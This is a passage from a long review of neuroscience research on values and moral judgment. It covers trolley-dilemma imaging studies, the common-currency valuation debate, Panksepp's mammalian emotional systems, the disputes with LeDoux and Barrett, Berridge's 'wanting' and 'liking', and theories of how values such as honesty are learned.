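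The two theories overlap. Supporters of the map theory accept that the OFC helps compute value, and they treat value as part of the map. Knudsen and Wallis have proposed that the central OFC sets and updates the values of task states that other areas help to represent. In his 2025 review, Barack describes the debate as still lively, with value theory and task state theory as the two dominant accounts. He also observes that supporters of the two theories draw on different evidence, emphasizing some findings over other, sometimes contradictory, ones. He attributes this to researchers' different hypotheses about what the region computes.

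## Do moral judgments use the same brain systems as choices between goods?

Neuroeconomists developed their theories by studying choices with no moral stakes, while psychologists who study moral judgment started with dilemmas in which someone dies whatever one does. For about a decade, the psychologists' leading theory described moral judgment as a competition between emotion and reasoning, without a common currency. In 2010, one of the theory's founders reported that brain regions known to track the value of money and food also track the expected value of saving lives. Researchers still disagree about how much the brain systems for the two kinds of choice overlap.

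### The switch and the footbridge

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people think she should. In the footbridge case, she stands on a bridge over the track beside a large stranger, and she can stop the trolley only by pushing him in front of it. Most people think that would be wrong, although either act kills one person and saves five.

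Philosophers have found the difference hard to justify. One suggestion is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, whereas the person on the side track is merely in the way. But suppose the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if the person's body did not stop it. Diverting the trolley now uses that person as a means too, and most people still approve.

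Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, tried to explain why people judge the cases differently, without trying to justify the difference. They proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotional response than the thought of hitting a switch, and that this response produces the verdict.

One dilemma of each kind would give too little fMRI data to compare, so the researchers needed a set of each. They called a dilemma "personal" if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group by some means other than redirecting an existing threat. Examples are the footbridge case and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The "impersonal" dilemmas included the switch case, where the bystander only redirects an existing danger, and keeping the money from a lost wallet. A third set had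 no moral content, such as choosing whether to travel by bus or train.

Nine undergraduates judged 60 such dilemmas in the scanner, rating each proposed act "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Nine others then judged a partly revised set. In both groups, personal dilemmas produced more activity than the other two kinds in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus (towards the back of the brain's inner surface) and the angular gyrus on both sides, near the temporoparietal junction. Earlier studies had associated these areas with emotion. Personal dilemmas also produced less activity in parietal areas associated with working memory. Overall, brain activity during impersonal moral dilemmas was more like activity during non-moral choices, such as between a bus and a train, than activity during personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge.

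The link to emotion was indirect. In a follow-up, five participants also named the colours of emotional and neutral words, and the emotional words produced no significant activity in the areas that personal dilemmas had activated. Greene and colleagues concluded that reading upsetting words could not by itself explain their main result. The result also makes it less certain that activity in those areas is a sign of emotion, though five people are too few to settle the question.

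The experiment was also poorly suited to finding brain systems that moral and ordinary choices share. A magnetic artefact prevented the researchers from imaging the OFC, where the clearest value signals come from. And if people use the same neurons to the same degree for both kinds of choice, subtracting one condition from the other removes that activity from the results.

### The dual-process theory and its missing delay

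Greene and his collaborators developed these results into the dual-process theory of moral judgment. The theory holds that characteristically deontological judgments, such as disapproving of killing one person to save several, come from automatic emotional responses, while characteristically utilitarian judgments, such as approving of the killing, come from slower, controlled reasoning. The ethical conclusions that some have drawn from the theory are a separate matter.

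The theory predicts that people who approve of pushing the stranger should take longer to answer, because they have to override an emotional response. People are similarly slow to name the green ink of the printed word "red", because they have to override the urge to read it. In the 2001 data, approvals did take longer than disapprovals for personal dilemmas, but not for the others. To check whether people were simply slow to give unusual answers, the researchers included cases like that of a mother who must smother her crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding and killing a whole group. Most participants approved, and they were still slow to do so.

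The delay was an artefact. McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie reanalysed the response times and found that the "personal" set contained several cases in which the harm had no compelling benefit to anyone else, and that participants rejected these quickly. Suppose people take six seconds over any real conflict, whichever way they decide, and four seconds to reject a pointless killing. If half of all rejections concern pointless killings, the average rejection takes five seconds and the average approval six, even though approving takes no longer than rejecting in any real conflict. In his reply, *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009), Greene accepted that the response times gave his theory no support.

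He argued that later evidence did. In a 2008 experiment, he and his colleagues used only dilemmas with a real conflict and gave participants an extra mental load. The load slowed utilitarian judgments but did not affect deontological ones, as one would expect if only utilitarian judgments depend on controlled reasoning. Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004), in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, had already linked activity in the dlPFC, a region associated with cognitive control, with utilitarian answers to difficult personal dilemmas. Other researchers found more utilitarian judgments among people with a larger working memory and among patients with damage to the vmPFC.

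In the load experiment, participants who often made utilitarian judgments made them faster than deontological ones when there was no load. Greene suggested that some further process speeds these people up, but left identifying it to future research. Until someone identifies it, the theory explains why distraction interferes with utilitarian judgments better than it explains how long they take.

Researchers also don't know exactly which feature of the footbridge case puts people off. Greene described the personal/impersonal distinction as a guess that he had expected to replace. Physical contact, the intention to harm, and the directness of the harm are all candidates. The emotional difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas is also less clear than those labels suggest. In *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?*, 261 people reported their feelings before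 and after reading dilemmas, and both kinds increased their negative emotions, including guilt and hostility. The dual-process theory could still be correct, because it only requires that something about the footbridge case triggers a stronger automatic response.

Greene also conceded that a single system could in principle produce these judgments by giving weight to both the features that make a harm personal and the number of lives saved. Two opposed influences on a judgment therefore don't show that two systems produce it.

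### The value of an action and the value of an outcome

The psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed in 2013 that the two influences are both values, acquired in different ways. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) explains that, on this account, people can value an action in itself ("lying is wrong") or value its expected consequences ("if I lie, I will hurt her"). The distinction comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent can store a value for each action based on how that action turned out before, or work out what the action will lead to this time.

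Suppose a child pushes other children. Each time, the victim cries and an adult scolds her, an experience worth −10 to her. After each push, she moves the stored value of pushing, *Q*, halfway towards what she has just experienced:

new *Q* = old *Q* + 0.5 × (−10 − old *Q*).

Starting from 0, the value falls to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75. She has also flicked many switches without notable consequences, so the stored value of flicking a switch stays at 0. Years later she considers the trolley problem. If each life counts as 1 and she adds the two values, she gets the following.

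| Case | Stored value of the action | Expected value of the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, five people in danger | 0 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 4 |
| Footbridge, five people in danger | −8.75 | 5 − 1 = 4 | −4.75 |
| Footbridge, twenty people in danger | −8.75 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 10.25 |

She flicks the switch and refuses to push, but would push to save twenty people. Someone with an absolute rule against pushing would refuse even then. The invented numbers also imply that she should feel reluctant to push the man if he were an actor who had agreed to fall onto a mattress. She would know that nobody would get hurt, but the stored value would still be −8.75.

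On this account, moral judgment needs no special brain systems, because people make moral judgments using two ways of valuing actions that they also use outside morality. A rat that has learned to avoid a lever has stored a value for pressing it, and a shopper who compares prices works out the outcomes of each choice. The distinction between these two ways of valuing replaces the one between emotion and reasoning, and neuroscientists can look for it in tasks without moral content. The account does not require the brain to keep both values in one place or on one scale. Adding them in the table was a convenience, and they could instead compete for control of the decision.

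### Lives multiplied by probabilities

Many moral decisions, especially in public policy, involve uncertain outcomes. If the push in the footbridge case had only a 50% chance of stopping the trolley, its expected value would fall from 4 to 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5. An investor combines the size of a gain with its probability in the same way.

In *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms to Integrate Representations of Probability and Magnitude*, Shenhav and Greene (2010) examined whether the brain treats the two calculations alike by varying both the number of lives at stake and the probability of the outcome. Putting 20 people at a 40% risk of death and putting 10 people at an 80% risk both lead to eight expected deaths, so a region that represents expected value should respond equally to both. Activity in the vmPFC and the striatum followed expected value, as it does for uncertain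 sums of money. Shenhav told the Harvard Gazette (2010) that our capacity for life-and-death decisions seems to depend on brain structures that first evolved for more basic decisions, such as how to get calories.

That conclusion rests on a comparison with earlier studies, in which other people and animals chose between goods like money and food. The same region can be active across studies even if different neurons are involved, as with the overlap between money and juice. The experiment also measured something narrower than moral preference. Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, point out that expected deaths are an objective quantity. Two people who disagree about whether it is permissible to sacrifice a life to save others would still agree that a 40% chance of 20 deaths means eight expected deaths. A brain signal that tracks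 this number might therefore reflect information that everyone uses, but not what makes their verdicts differ.

### One equation for patients and francs

Ugazio and colleagues tried to measure those differences. They began by noting that many people think it is wrong to put a price on life, and are outraged when a car company does so in deciding whether to recall a dangerous model. This resistance may mean that people's brains do not value lives and money on the same scale.

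Twenty-five students in Zurich made two kinds of choice in the scanner. In the financial task, they chose between 20 francs today and an amount from 20 to 120 francs after a delay of up to 180 days. In the moral task, they decided whether to turn off a coma patient's life support and use his organs to save between one and ten others. The patient ranged from a man with no criminal record to a serial killer, and the people waiting for organs had no criminal record.

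The same kind of equation described both tasks:

value of the later money = amount / (1 + *K*f × *T*),

value of saving the group = number of lives / (1 + *K*m × *D*).

Here *T* is how long the delay feels to the participant, and *D* is how much she thinks the patient deserves to live, both on a scale from 0 to 100. *K*f measures how much the delay matters to her, and *K*m measures how much the patient's deservingness matters to her. With a *K*f of 0.01 and a delay that she rates at 50, 60 francs are worth 60/(1 + 0.5) = 40 francs to her now. With a *K*m of 0.1, saving ten people is worth 10 to her if she rates the patient at 0, but only 10/(1 + 9) = 1 if she rates him at 90. Participants differed widely in both *K*s, and the equations fitted their choices very closely. A participant's *K* in one task did not predict her *K* in the other (*r* = −0.05).

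A search found no brain area where activity correlated with both financial and moral value. Financial value correlated with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. As the moral value of saving the group rose, activity increased in the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the inferior parietal lobule. It decreased in the right temporoparietal junction, the dlPFC and the posterior cingulate cortex, which were therefore most active when the participant had most reason to spare the patient. Activity in these last three areas correlated significantly more strongly with moral value than with financial value, but this was not true of the areas where activity increased.

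Ugazio and colleagues concluded that the brain values lives and money in at least partly distinct currencies. Their study is the most direct comparison of the two, because the same people made matched choices about both and the analysis used each person's own values. They also restricted the analysis to trials on which the two tasks were equally difficult. But the result doesn't fully support the conclusion, for several reasons.

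Ugazio and colleagues found no overlap, but with 25 participants they may have been unable to detect a faint one. They acknowledge that the vmPFC might represent moral value in fine patterns that their method could not pick up. The location of the financial signal is also less clear than the abstract suggests. They place it in the vmPFC, but the strongest response in their results lies near the top of the medial prefrontal cortex, in a part other researchers would call dorsomedial.

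A more important problem is that other things change along with moral value. An innocent patient lowers the value of saving the group, but participants may also imagine his point of view more vividly than a serial killer's. The temporoparietal junction is well known for its role in thinking about other minds. Ugazio and colleagues consider it highly implausible that perspective-taking varied with value in only one of the tasks, but it seems likely to vary with a patient's criminal record and unlikely to vary with a delay in payment. They themselves suggest that the activity might encode how much the patient deserves to live. If so, the region supplies one component of the value, and it is still unknown where the brain combines the components.

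### Fairness, purity, pride and things not for sale

All these experiments concern killing, injury or money. People also condemn disloyalty, disrespect and sexual practices that harm nobody, so a system for weighing lives might cover only a small part of morality.

Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, Hopp and colleagues (2023) scanned people while they judged short descriptions of acts that violate each foundation or only break a social convention. Moral violations as a group activated regions that other research has linked to understanding other minds. The detailed pattern of cortical activity differed between foundations, and responses varied with whether a participant was liberal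 or conservative. These results are consistent with a shared system that processes different kinds of content. The differences between foundations could also come from the stories, because a description of an assault evokes different images and bodily feelings from a description of a betrayal, and a program that classifies brain patterns can use any consistent difference. Because the study didn't include choices between goods, it can't show whether the shared activity is specific to moral judgment.

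*The neural basis of human social values (2009)* varied who acts instead. Participants imagined treating someone in a way that fits a value such as generosity, which brings pride, or violates it, which brings guilt. They also imagined someone treating them in these ways, which brings gratitude or indignation. In all four conditions, the front of the upper temporal lobe became more active as conceptual detail increased. The researchers inferred that this area holds the stable meaning of the value while other areas supply the feeling. Indignation activated the outer OFC and the insula. The front of the vmPFC became more active with both pride and guilt. A value signal should rise with pride and fall with guilt, so this activity looks more like a measure of how much the act matters to the person's view of herself.

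The evidence is thinner for the values that Schwartz catalogued. Brosch, Sander and their co-authors found different brain areas for importance and for liking, but they changed both the question and the items. They asked how important it is to correct injustice, for example, and how appealing an apple is. To separate the effects of the question and the items, a researcher would also have to ask how important an apple is and how much the participant likes correcting injustice.

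Values that people refuse to trade for money should be the hardest case for a common currency. Berns and colleagues found more ventrolateral prefrontal and temporoparietal activity for answers that people refused to sell. They took this as a sign that people don't represent such values in terms of costs and benefits. According to Decety and colleagues, the ventrolateral response was also stronger in people who were less willing to disavow a view after learning how many others held it. But refusing to sell goes along with being certain and having a ready-made rule, and the experiments did not vary these separately. When people refuse every price up to 100 dollars, it could also mean that they put a very high value on the answer.

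Other studies of strong convictions suggest the opposite. In one described by Decety and colleagues, students looked at photographs of violent protests and rated how appropriate the violence was. When the students supported the protesters' cause, activity in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum rose with those ratings and with the strength of the students' moral conviction. These two areas are the strongest candidates for carrying a general value signal. But a student who feels strongly about a cause presumably also enjoys seeing her side fight for it, so the activity might reflect her pleasure rather than her judgment that the violence is right.

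### Shared machinery, separate inputs

Recent reviews disagree more about how to describe the data than about the data themselves. Decety and colleagues claim that a general system, which includes the ventral striatum and the vmPFC, encodes the worth of anything from food to political ideals, and that moral values have no neural architecture of their own. In their account, the temporoparietal junction and medial prefrontal cortex provide this system with information about what other people intend and feel. Recordings of electrical activity offer some support for this flow of information. When people see someone come to harm, the area around the right temporoparietal junction responds after about 62 milliseconds, the amygdala responds within 200 milliseconds, and the vmPFC responds later. This order is consistent with information flowing towards the vmPFC, but does not prove that one area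 drives the next.

*Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 articles that used dilemmas (713 participants) and 28 that used plain judgments of good or bad conduct (755 participants). Both kinds of task consistently activated the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and the temporoparietal junction. In 2001, Greene and colleagues, whose study is one of the 22, found activation close to these areas and attributed it to emotion. Fu and colleagues instead associate the temporoparietal junction with inferring what others think.

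The role of the vmPFC is less clear. Fu and colleagues include it in the core shared by plain judgments and dilemmas, but when they analyzed the two separately, they found it only for plain judgments. A strict overlap cannot contain an area that is missing from one of the two maps, so the vmPFC probably entered the shared core because the researchers pooled the data. They also found that plain judgments engage it more than dilemmas do, but they used a lenient statistical threshold, and the difference was no longer significant when they compared only material about bad conduct.

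Differences in the control tasks could explain this pattern. Most of the dilemma studies subtracted activity during non-moral dilemmas, which are also choices between options. Many of the studies of plain judgments subtracted activity during tasks such as checking grammar, which involve no such choice. If the vmPFC helps to weigh options of every kind, its activity should cancel out in the dilemma studies but remain in the others, which matches what Fu and colleagues found. Their meta-analysis doesn't compare moral judgments with choices about money, so it can't test this explanation directly.

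The results as a whole best fit a general valuation system that receives different inputs. When people decide whether to give money to charity, vmPFC activity tracks the combined worth of the options, and the temporoparietal junction apparently contributes social information. Ugazio and colleagues accept this account for choices that mix moral and financial concerns, but argue that judgments about lives alone can bypass the vmPFC. However, Shenhav and Greene found that vmPFC activity tracked expected lives when no money was at stake. The case for a wholly separate moral system therefore depends heavily on one small study, in which some areas did not distinguish moral from financial value. The evidence for a single scale is no stronger, because nobody has shown that saving a life and receiving a sum of money produce the same response when a person values them equally.

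A better experiment would keep the act the same and change only the kind of judgment. Decety and colleagues describe a version without brain imaging, in which people evaluated everyday acts such as recycling by whether they were morally good or bad, or by how practical or pleasant they were. The moral evaluations were faster and more extreme, and participants were more inclined to think that everyone should act the same way. If people made both kinds of evaluation in a scanner, any difference in brain activity could not come from differences in what they were judging, such as the trolley, the patient or the money.

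## Are human values built on emotional systems shared with other mammals?

Most of the brain areas in those studies of moral judgment lie in the cortex, the outer layer that is unusually large in humans. Affective neuroscientists often study structures below the cortex that people share with rats and cats. If human values originate in these structures, researchers could learn something about those values by studying animals that make no value judgments.

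### Three layers of human values

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) divides human values into a mammalian, a cognitive and a cultural part. The three might combine in a family meal. People feed their young, as other mammals do, but only people plan a menu a week ahead. The rule that nobody eats before the host comes from the history of a particular culture, and a child can learn it without having lived through that history. Sarma and Hay think much of what people call values grew out of cognition and history, so they do not equate mammalian values with human ones.

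They also suggest that conflicts between people may be shallower than they look. Suppose one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. If the first really wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit both. Opposing positions in disputes between cultures might likewise express the same mammalian values. But a shared motive can also cause a conflict. If two parents each need the last dose of a medicine for their own children, no third option will satisfy both.

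Sarma and Hay use the term "neural correlates of values" for the brain structures that underlie motivation and emotion in all mammals. They use "correlate" more loosely than brain imaging does, since these structures correlate with emotional behaviour, mostly in animals. They link emotions to values conditionally, saying that the structures matter to the extent that human values are intertwined with emotions.

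They propose a future test in which software would infer goals from the behaviour in videos of people and, separately, of other mammals. Researchers could then compare the two sets of goals. Similar goals would support the thesis, but a video of someone keeping a promise does not show whether she thinks doing so is right or merely useful.

### Panksepp's seven systems

The account of the mammalian layer comes from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who coined the term "affective neuroscience". He concluded that mammals have at least seven emotional systems: SEEKING (exploring and pursuing), RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE (nurturing the young), PANIC/GRIEF (distress at separation) and PLAY. He capitalized the names to show that he meant particular brain networks rather than fear or care in the ordinary sense.

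Sarma and Hay summarise the proposed anatomy. SEEKING involves the brain's dopamine systems, especially regions connected with the ventral tegmental area in the midbrain and the nucleus accumbens in the ventral striatum. RAGE runs through the inner parts of the amygdala and hypothalamus to the periaqueductal gray (PAG) in the midbrain. FEAR involves the same three structures, but mostly different parts of them. Researchers have localised PLAY less precisely.

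The seven systems match only some of Schwartz's ten types of value. Benevolence resembles CARE, security may draw on FEAR, and stimulation on SEEKING. Power has no system of its own. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (Davis and Montag, 2019) reports that Panksepp considered adding social dominance to his list but decided that it was probably acquired. Tradition and universalism would also have to come largely from cognition and history.

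Panksepp did not think the seven systems explain all of human emotional life. In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, Panksepp (2011) distinguishes three levels: raw emotions (primary), what an animal learns through them (secondary), and thoughts about them (tertiary). Shame, guilt and a sense of justice belong at least partly to the tertiary level, which he thought researchers could study well only in humans. Most of his evidence therefore concerns the primary level, which is the furthest from value judgments.

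### Switching emotions on with a current

Panksepp's main method was to pass a weak current through a spot in an animal's brain, watch what it did, and then let it control the current. In his doctoral research, described by Davis and Montag, he produced two kinds of attack in rats. In one, a rat attacked another rat in apparent rage, and in the other, it quietly bit a mouse, as a predator would. The rats worked to turn off the current that produced the angry attack and to turn on the current that produced the quiet one. Both looked like aggression, but the rats' preferences showed that they were different states.

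Other researchers traced the RAGE system in cats by stimulating some brain regions and damaging others. Stimulating the amygdala made the cats aggressive, but not if the hypothalamus or the PAG was damaged. Stimulating the hypothalamus worked without the amygdala but not without the PAG, and stimulating the PAG worked without either of the other two. Davis and Montag take this as evidence that the lowest level matters most for emotion. But damage to the last stage of a pathway stops its output whatever the earlier stages do, so the PAG could be where rage arises or only where the brain organises an attack.

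Rats' calls give another measure. Rats make long calls at about 22 kilohertz in unpleasant situations and short chirps at about 50 kilohertz in pleasant ones. Panksepp reports that rats would work to stimulate any brain site where stimulation produced chirps. He argued that such states must feel good or bad to the animal, because rewards and punishments routinely feel good or bad to humans.

People can describe what stimulation feels like. Panksepp reports that stimulating the human PAG causes intense feelings that fade quickly when the current stops. White (2026), in *Affect before diagnosis*, adds that some patients feel mirth during laughing fits caused by seizures in the hypothalamus. In patients with Parkinson's disease, stimulating another deep structure, the subthalamic nucleus, has caused laughter with mirth but also crying without sadness. The crying complicates Panksepp's argument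 because it shows that a current can produce the outward signs of an emotion without the feeling. An animal's cries are therefore weaker evidence of its feelings than its efforts to turn the current on or off.

### What survives without a cortex

If emotions start below the cortex, animals without a cortex should still have them. Davis and Montag summarise experiments on rats that lost their cortex as newborns. The rats suckled, groomed themselves and grew to nearly normal weight. Six of eight females raised litters, and young rats without a cortex played as much as other rats. When Panksepp's group repeated the play experiment, the rats without a cortex invited others to play as usual but pinned them down less often and for less time. The researchers attributed this to clumsier movement and a weaker sense of touch.

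In a teaching exercise, 16 graduate students watched a pair of young rats for half an hour and tried to identify which one had no cortex. White reports that 12 chose the wrong animal, because the rat without a cortex seemed more engaged and curious. If the students' answers were independent, random guessing would produce 12 or more errors only about 4% of the time, so they were apparently not just guessing. Removing the cortex seems to have changed the rat's behaviour in a way that made it look livelier.

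Much smaller damage to one region of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, had a larger effect. It reduced pinning by 73%, and those rats also invited play less. Together these results are good evidence that rats can develop the urge to play without a cortex.

Rats still play after their cortex is removed, but *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* reports that they need cortical systems, especially in the prefrontal cortex, to adjust their play to what a partner does and who the partner is. This limits the importance of the first finding for human values, many of which concern how to treat different people.

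The human evidence is harder to interpret. Some children born with almost no cerebral cortex smile, laugh, fuss and cry at appropriate moments, according to a review by the neuroscientist Björn Merker that Davis and Montag cite. But scans can't always establish that no cortex remains. In *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage*, Panksepp, Fuchs and colleagues (2007) accept that adults who lost their entire neocortex would fall into a persistent vegetative state, in which they sometimes wake but show no sign of awareness. They suspect that raw feelings such as thirst may remain even then. Patients in this state can't report whether they have such feelings, so the safest conclusion is that emotional behaviour can develop without a cortex, at least when the loss comes very early.

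### Survival circuits or feelings

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux spent decades studying how rats learn that a harmless signal predicts a shock. His findings helped make the amygdala famous as the brain's "fear centre", a name he thinks is a mistake. LeDoux (2022) argues in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* that mammals share defensive survival circuits, which detect threats and trigger freezing, flight and changes in the body. In his view, conscious fear is distinct from these responses, and cognitive circuits in the cortex construct it.

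Suppose a hiker sees a snake, freezes and feels afraid. On LeDoux's account, information about the snake takes one route through the amygdala, which makes her freeze, and another to the cortex, which contributes to her fear. Freezing and fear usually occur together because the snake causes both, and neither has to cause the other. A researcher could therefore find a strong correlation between amygdala activity and fear even if the amygdala didn't produce the feeling.

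LeDoux's evidence comes from cases where amygdala responses and conscious feelings occur separately. When researchers flash a threatening picture too briefly for people to notice, the amygdala and the body respond, but people report no fear. The same happens in some patients who cannot consciously see because of damage to the visual cortex. People with amygdala damage still have emotional experiences under some conditions.

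White cites the same kind of blind patients in support of Panksepp, arguing that their reactions to unseen faces show that emotion arises below the cortex. LeDoux holds that a patient who reports no fear isn't afraid, so the reactions must be something other than fear. The two accept the same observations but disagree about what counts as an emotion, so studying more of these patients would not settle the dispute.

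The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects both positions. *Going Native. Emotion Science in the Twenty-First Century* describes her view that people construct emotions from the language and concepts of their culture. She denies that a set of basic states underlies emotions, or that fear is just the conscious counterpart of a survival circuit. She infers that a growling dog almost certainly doesn't feel anger, because it lacks the concept.

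LeDoux's recent position is closer to hers than his talk of circuits suggests. According to a 2026 review of his book, *The Four Realms of Existence: A New Theory of Being Human*, he thinks someone without the word "fear" can feel aroused but not afraid. The reviewer points out that a feeling is then present before anyone labels it. This narrows the dispute with Panksepp to whether the unlabelled feeling is only arousal or already differs between fear, rage and grief.

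Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, accuses LeDoux of a double standard for accepting people's reports of their feelings but demanding proof for animals, when nobody can be certain what another adult feels either. Berridge also thinks emotions can occur without feelings. In one experiment he describes, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their ratings of their own mood did not change, but after happy faces they poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and would pay more for it, than after neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect.

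This experiment is a problem for both LeDoux's definition of emotion and Panksepp's argument about animals. Panksepp inferred that rats feel something because they work to turn a current on or off. If an unfelt reaction can change how much people drink and pay, then a rat's effort could also come from a state it doesn't feel. Panksepp could answer that such cases are exceptions, and that rewards usually feel good to people.

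### Experiments that could separate the positions

One experiment would test whether the seven states differ for an animal. Researchers could train a rat to press the left lever after stimulation of its FEAR system and the right lever after stimulation of its PANIC system. Then, without stimulation, they could expose it to the smell of a cat or separate it from its companions. If it pressed left for the cat and right for the separation, this would suggest that stimulation produces states like the natural ones, not just general arousal. Davis and Montag report that rats can distinguish stimulation of the hypothalamus from stimulation of the septal area, another deep brain region. They add that researchers still don't know how many distinct emotional states there are.

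The lever experiment could not show that the rats feel anything. To learn what the stimulation feels like, researchers would need people who already have electrodes implanted for medical reasons. They could stimulate the same spot while a patient watched a film of a comedy or a funeral, without telling the patient when the current was on. Panksepp's theory predicts the same emotion in both cases. If people instead construct emotions from concepts, their reports should change with the film.

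Recent publications mostly continue the argument. White assembles twelve lines of evidence for Panksepp's view, but writes as an advocate and draws on other people's results. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) rejects Panksepp's short list of emotions and classifies emotions by the particular reward or punishment involved and what the animal can do about it. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* (2025) describes a dispute between researchers who recognise separate emotions and those who place emotions on a few continuous dimensions. According to *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear*, most researchers now accept that animals have emotions, in the sense of reactions that prepare them to act, and disagree mainly about feelings.

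Sarma and Hay's thesis could still hold if LeDoux is right, because shared survival circuits could influence what people pursue. It would be weaker if Barrett is right, because a rat's FEAR and a person's fear of public disgrace would have little in common except the name, and the mammalian layer would explain less of what people value.

### Wanting without liking

An animal may work hard for something it doesn't enjoy. Berridge distinguishes "liking", the pleasure reaction to a reward, from "wanting", the motivational pull towards it, which depends on dopamine-related systems. The quotation marks show that these terms don't refer to conscious feelings or considered desires. For example, a student can consciously want to pass an exam without feeling this pull towards her books.

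Researchers measure "liking" in rats by filming their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson used a toxin to remove nearly all the dopamine from the striatum of some rats. The rats stopped eating and had to be fed by tube, yet they still licked their lips when sugar solution ran into their mouths. Losing dopamine had removed "wanting" and left "liking". In another experiment, a current in the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly but didn't increase their signs of pleasure at the taste. So a rat may be eager for a current that doesn't feel good.

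"Wanting" can also change before an animal has any new experience of the reward. In a later experiment from Berridge's laboratory, rats learned to avoid a lever that appeared just before an unpleasantly strong salt solution flowed into their mouths. The researchers then gave the rats injections that depleted their bodies of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although they had never tasted the solution while short of salt. A value stored from past experience, like the child's stored value of pushing in the trolley example, would still have been negative.

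The same processes can separate in people. Berridge describes cocaine addicts who worked for infusions too weak to produce any drug feeling they could report, and chose them over infusions of salt water. He thinks excessive "wanting" in addiction can diverge from what a person consciously desires. A smoker might feel a strong pull towards a cigarette but hardly enjoy it, wish to stop, and judge smoking to be bad.

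The phrase "the reward system" obscures these differences. A researcher asked what the smoker's reward system values could name what she "wants", what she "likes" or what she has learned to repeat, and none of these is her judgment that smoking is bad. The first two are hard to separate with brain imaging. Bartra and colleagues found a general value signal in the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine there contributes to "wanting", while opioid drugs injected into a small part of it increase signs of "liking" in rats, so higher activity in the area could reflect either.

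### From innate rewards to honesty with strangers

"Wanting" and "liking" don't explain how a person comes to hold a value that no rat has. Honesty towards strangers, like that of the trustee in Bern, is a good test because rats don't make promises. CARE evolved for offspring and other close companions, and FEAR of getting caught gives the trustee no reason to be honest when nobody can identify her. Panksepp's systems may produce the discomfort she would feel at cheating, but they don't explain why cheating is what makes her feel bad.

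Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has proposed that drives set largely by genes, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, train the cortex and several other areas, which learn nearly everything from scratch during a person's life. Panksepp had a similar view of the neocortex, and Davis and Montag cite an experiment on newborn ferrets to support it. Researchers rerouted visual signals to the ferrets' hearing area, which learned to process vision. This shows that experience can change what an area does, but not that the area started out blank.

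Suppose a child lies and her father looks disappointed. If his disappointment is innately unpleasant to her, her brain learns to predict the unpleasantness, eventually from just the thought of lying. Years later, the thought of cheating an anonymous investor also feels bad. Byrnes's account would predict that people with weak innate reactions to approval should be less honest when anonymous, even if they had the same upbringing. The innate reaction is the hard part to explain, because genes can't specify in advance how a particular child's cortex will represent her father or his disappointment. The account therefore needs some other way for an innate circuit to detect them.

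Shard theory gives learned habits more independence from the rewards that formed them. A "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Quintin Pope, one of the theory's developers, set out an early version in the discussion *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*. He observes that the brain slowly prunes circuits it doesn't use, so a circuit lasts longer if it leads a person to act in ways that keep it in use. Pope calls such circuits self-preserving and counts our values among them.

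His example is someone who learned early not to steal and later considers utilitarianism, under which robbing a bank could be right if the money made enough people happier. She might reject utilitarianism, apply it only to questions such as which charity to support, or adopt a version that includes a rule against stealing. In each case the older value limits the newer one. A trustee who learned as a child to keep promises to her friends might likewise keep a promise to a stranger, even without a reward, and dismiss arguments for making an exception.

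This account explains why a value can outlast its rewards, and it predicts that the order in which people learn values matters. Someone who learned to calculate benefits before she learned to keep promises should make more exceptions than someone who learned them in the opposite order. But the prediction is hard to test in the brain. Pope says the brain assembles a new configuration of circuits for each input, so researchers could not simply find the "keep promises" circuit and follow it over the years. The theory also doesn't explain why the child's rule extended to strangers instead of stopping at friends.

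Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, argues that human values are mainly concepts people absorb from their culture through how others talk, and that innate drives influence them only loosely. For example, a child hears "honest" used alongside "good" and "trustworthy" thousands of times. She comes to feel positively about honesty partly through these associations and partly through praise. If the people around her speak of honesty as owed to everyone, her concept includes strangers from the start, even if she has never been rewarded for being honest with them.

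Of the three accounts, Millidge's best explains why a person applies honesty to people she will never meet, and why societies might differ over whom it covers. It also allows for hypocrisy, because someone can have the concept of honesty and approve of it without being habitually honest. The promise-breakers in Bern presumably had the same concept of honesty as the promise-keepers. Millidge thinks culture guides people most when their basic needs are met, so his account suggests that hungry trustees would break more promises than well-fed ones.

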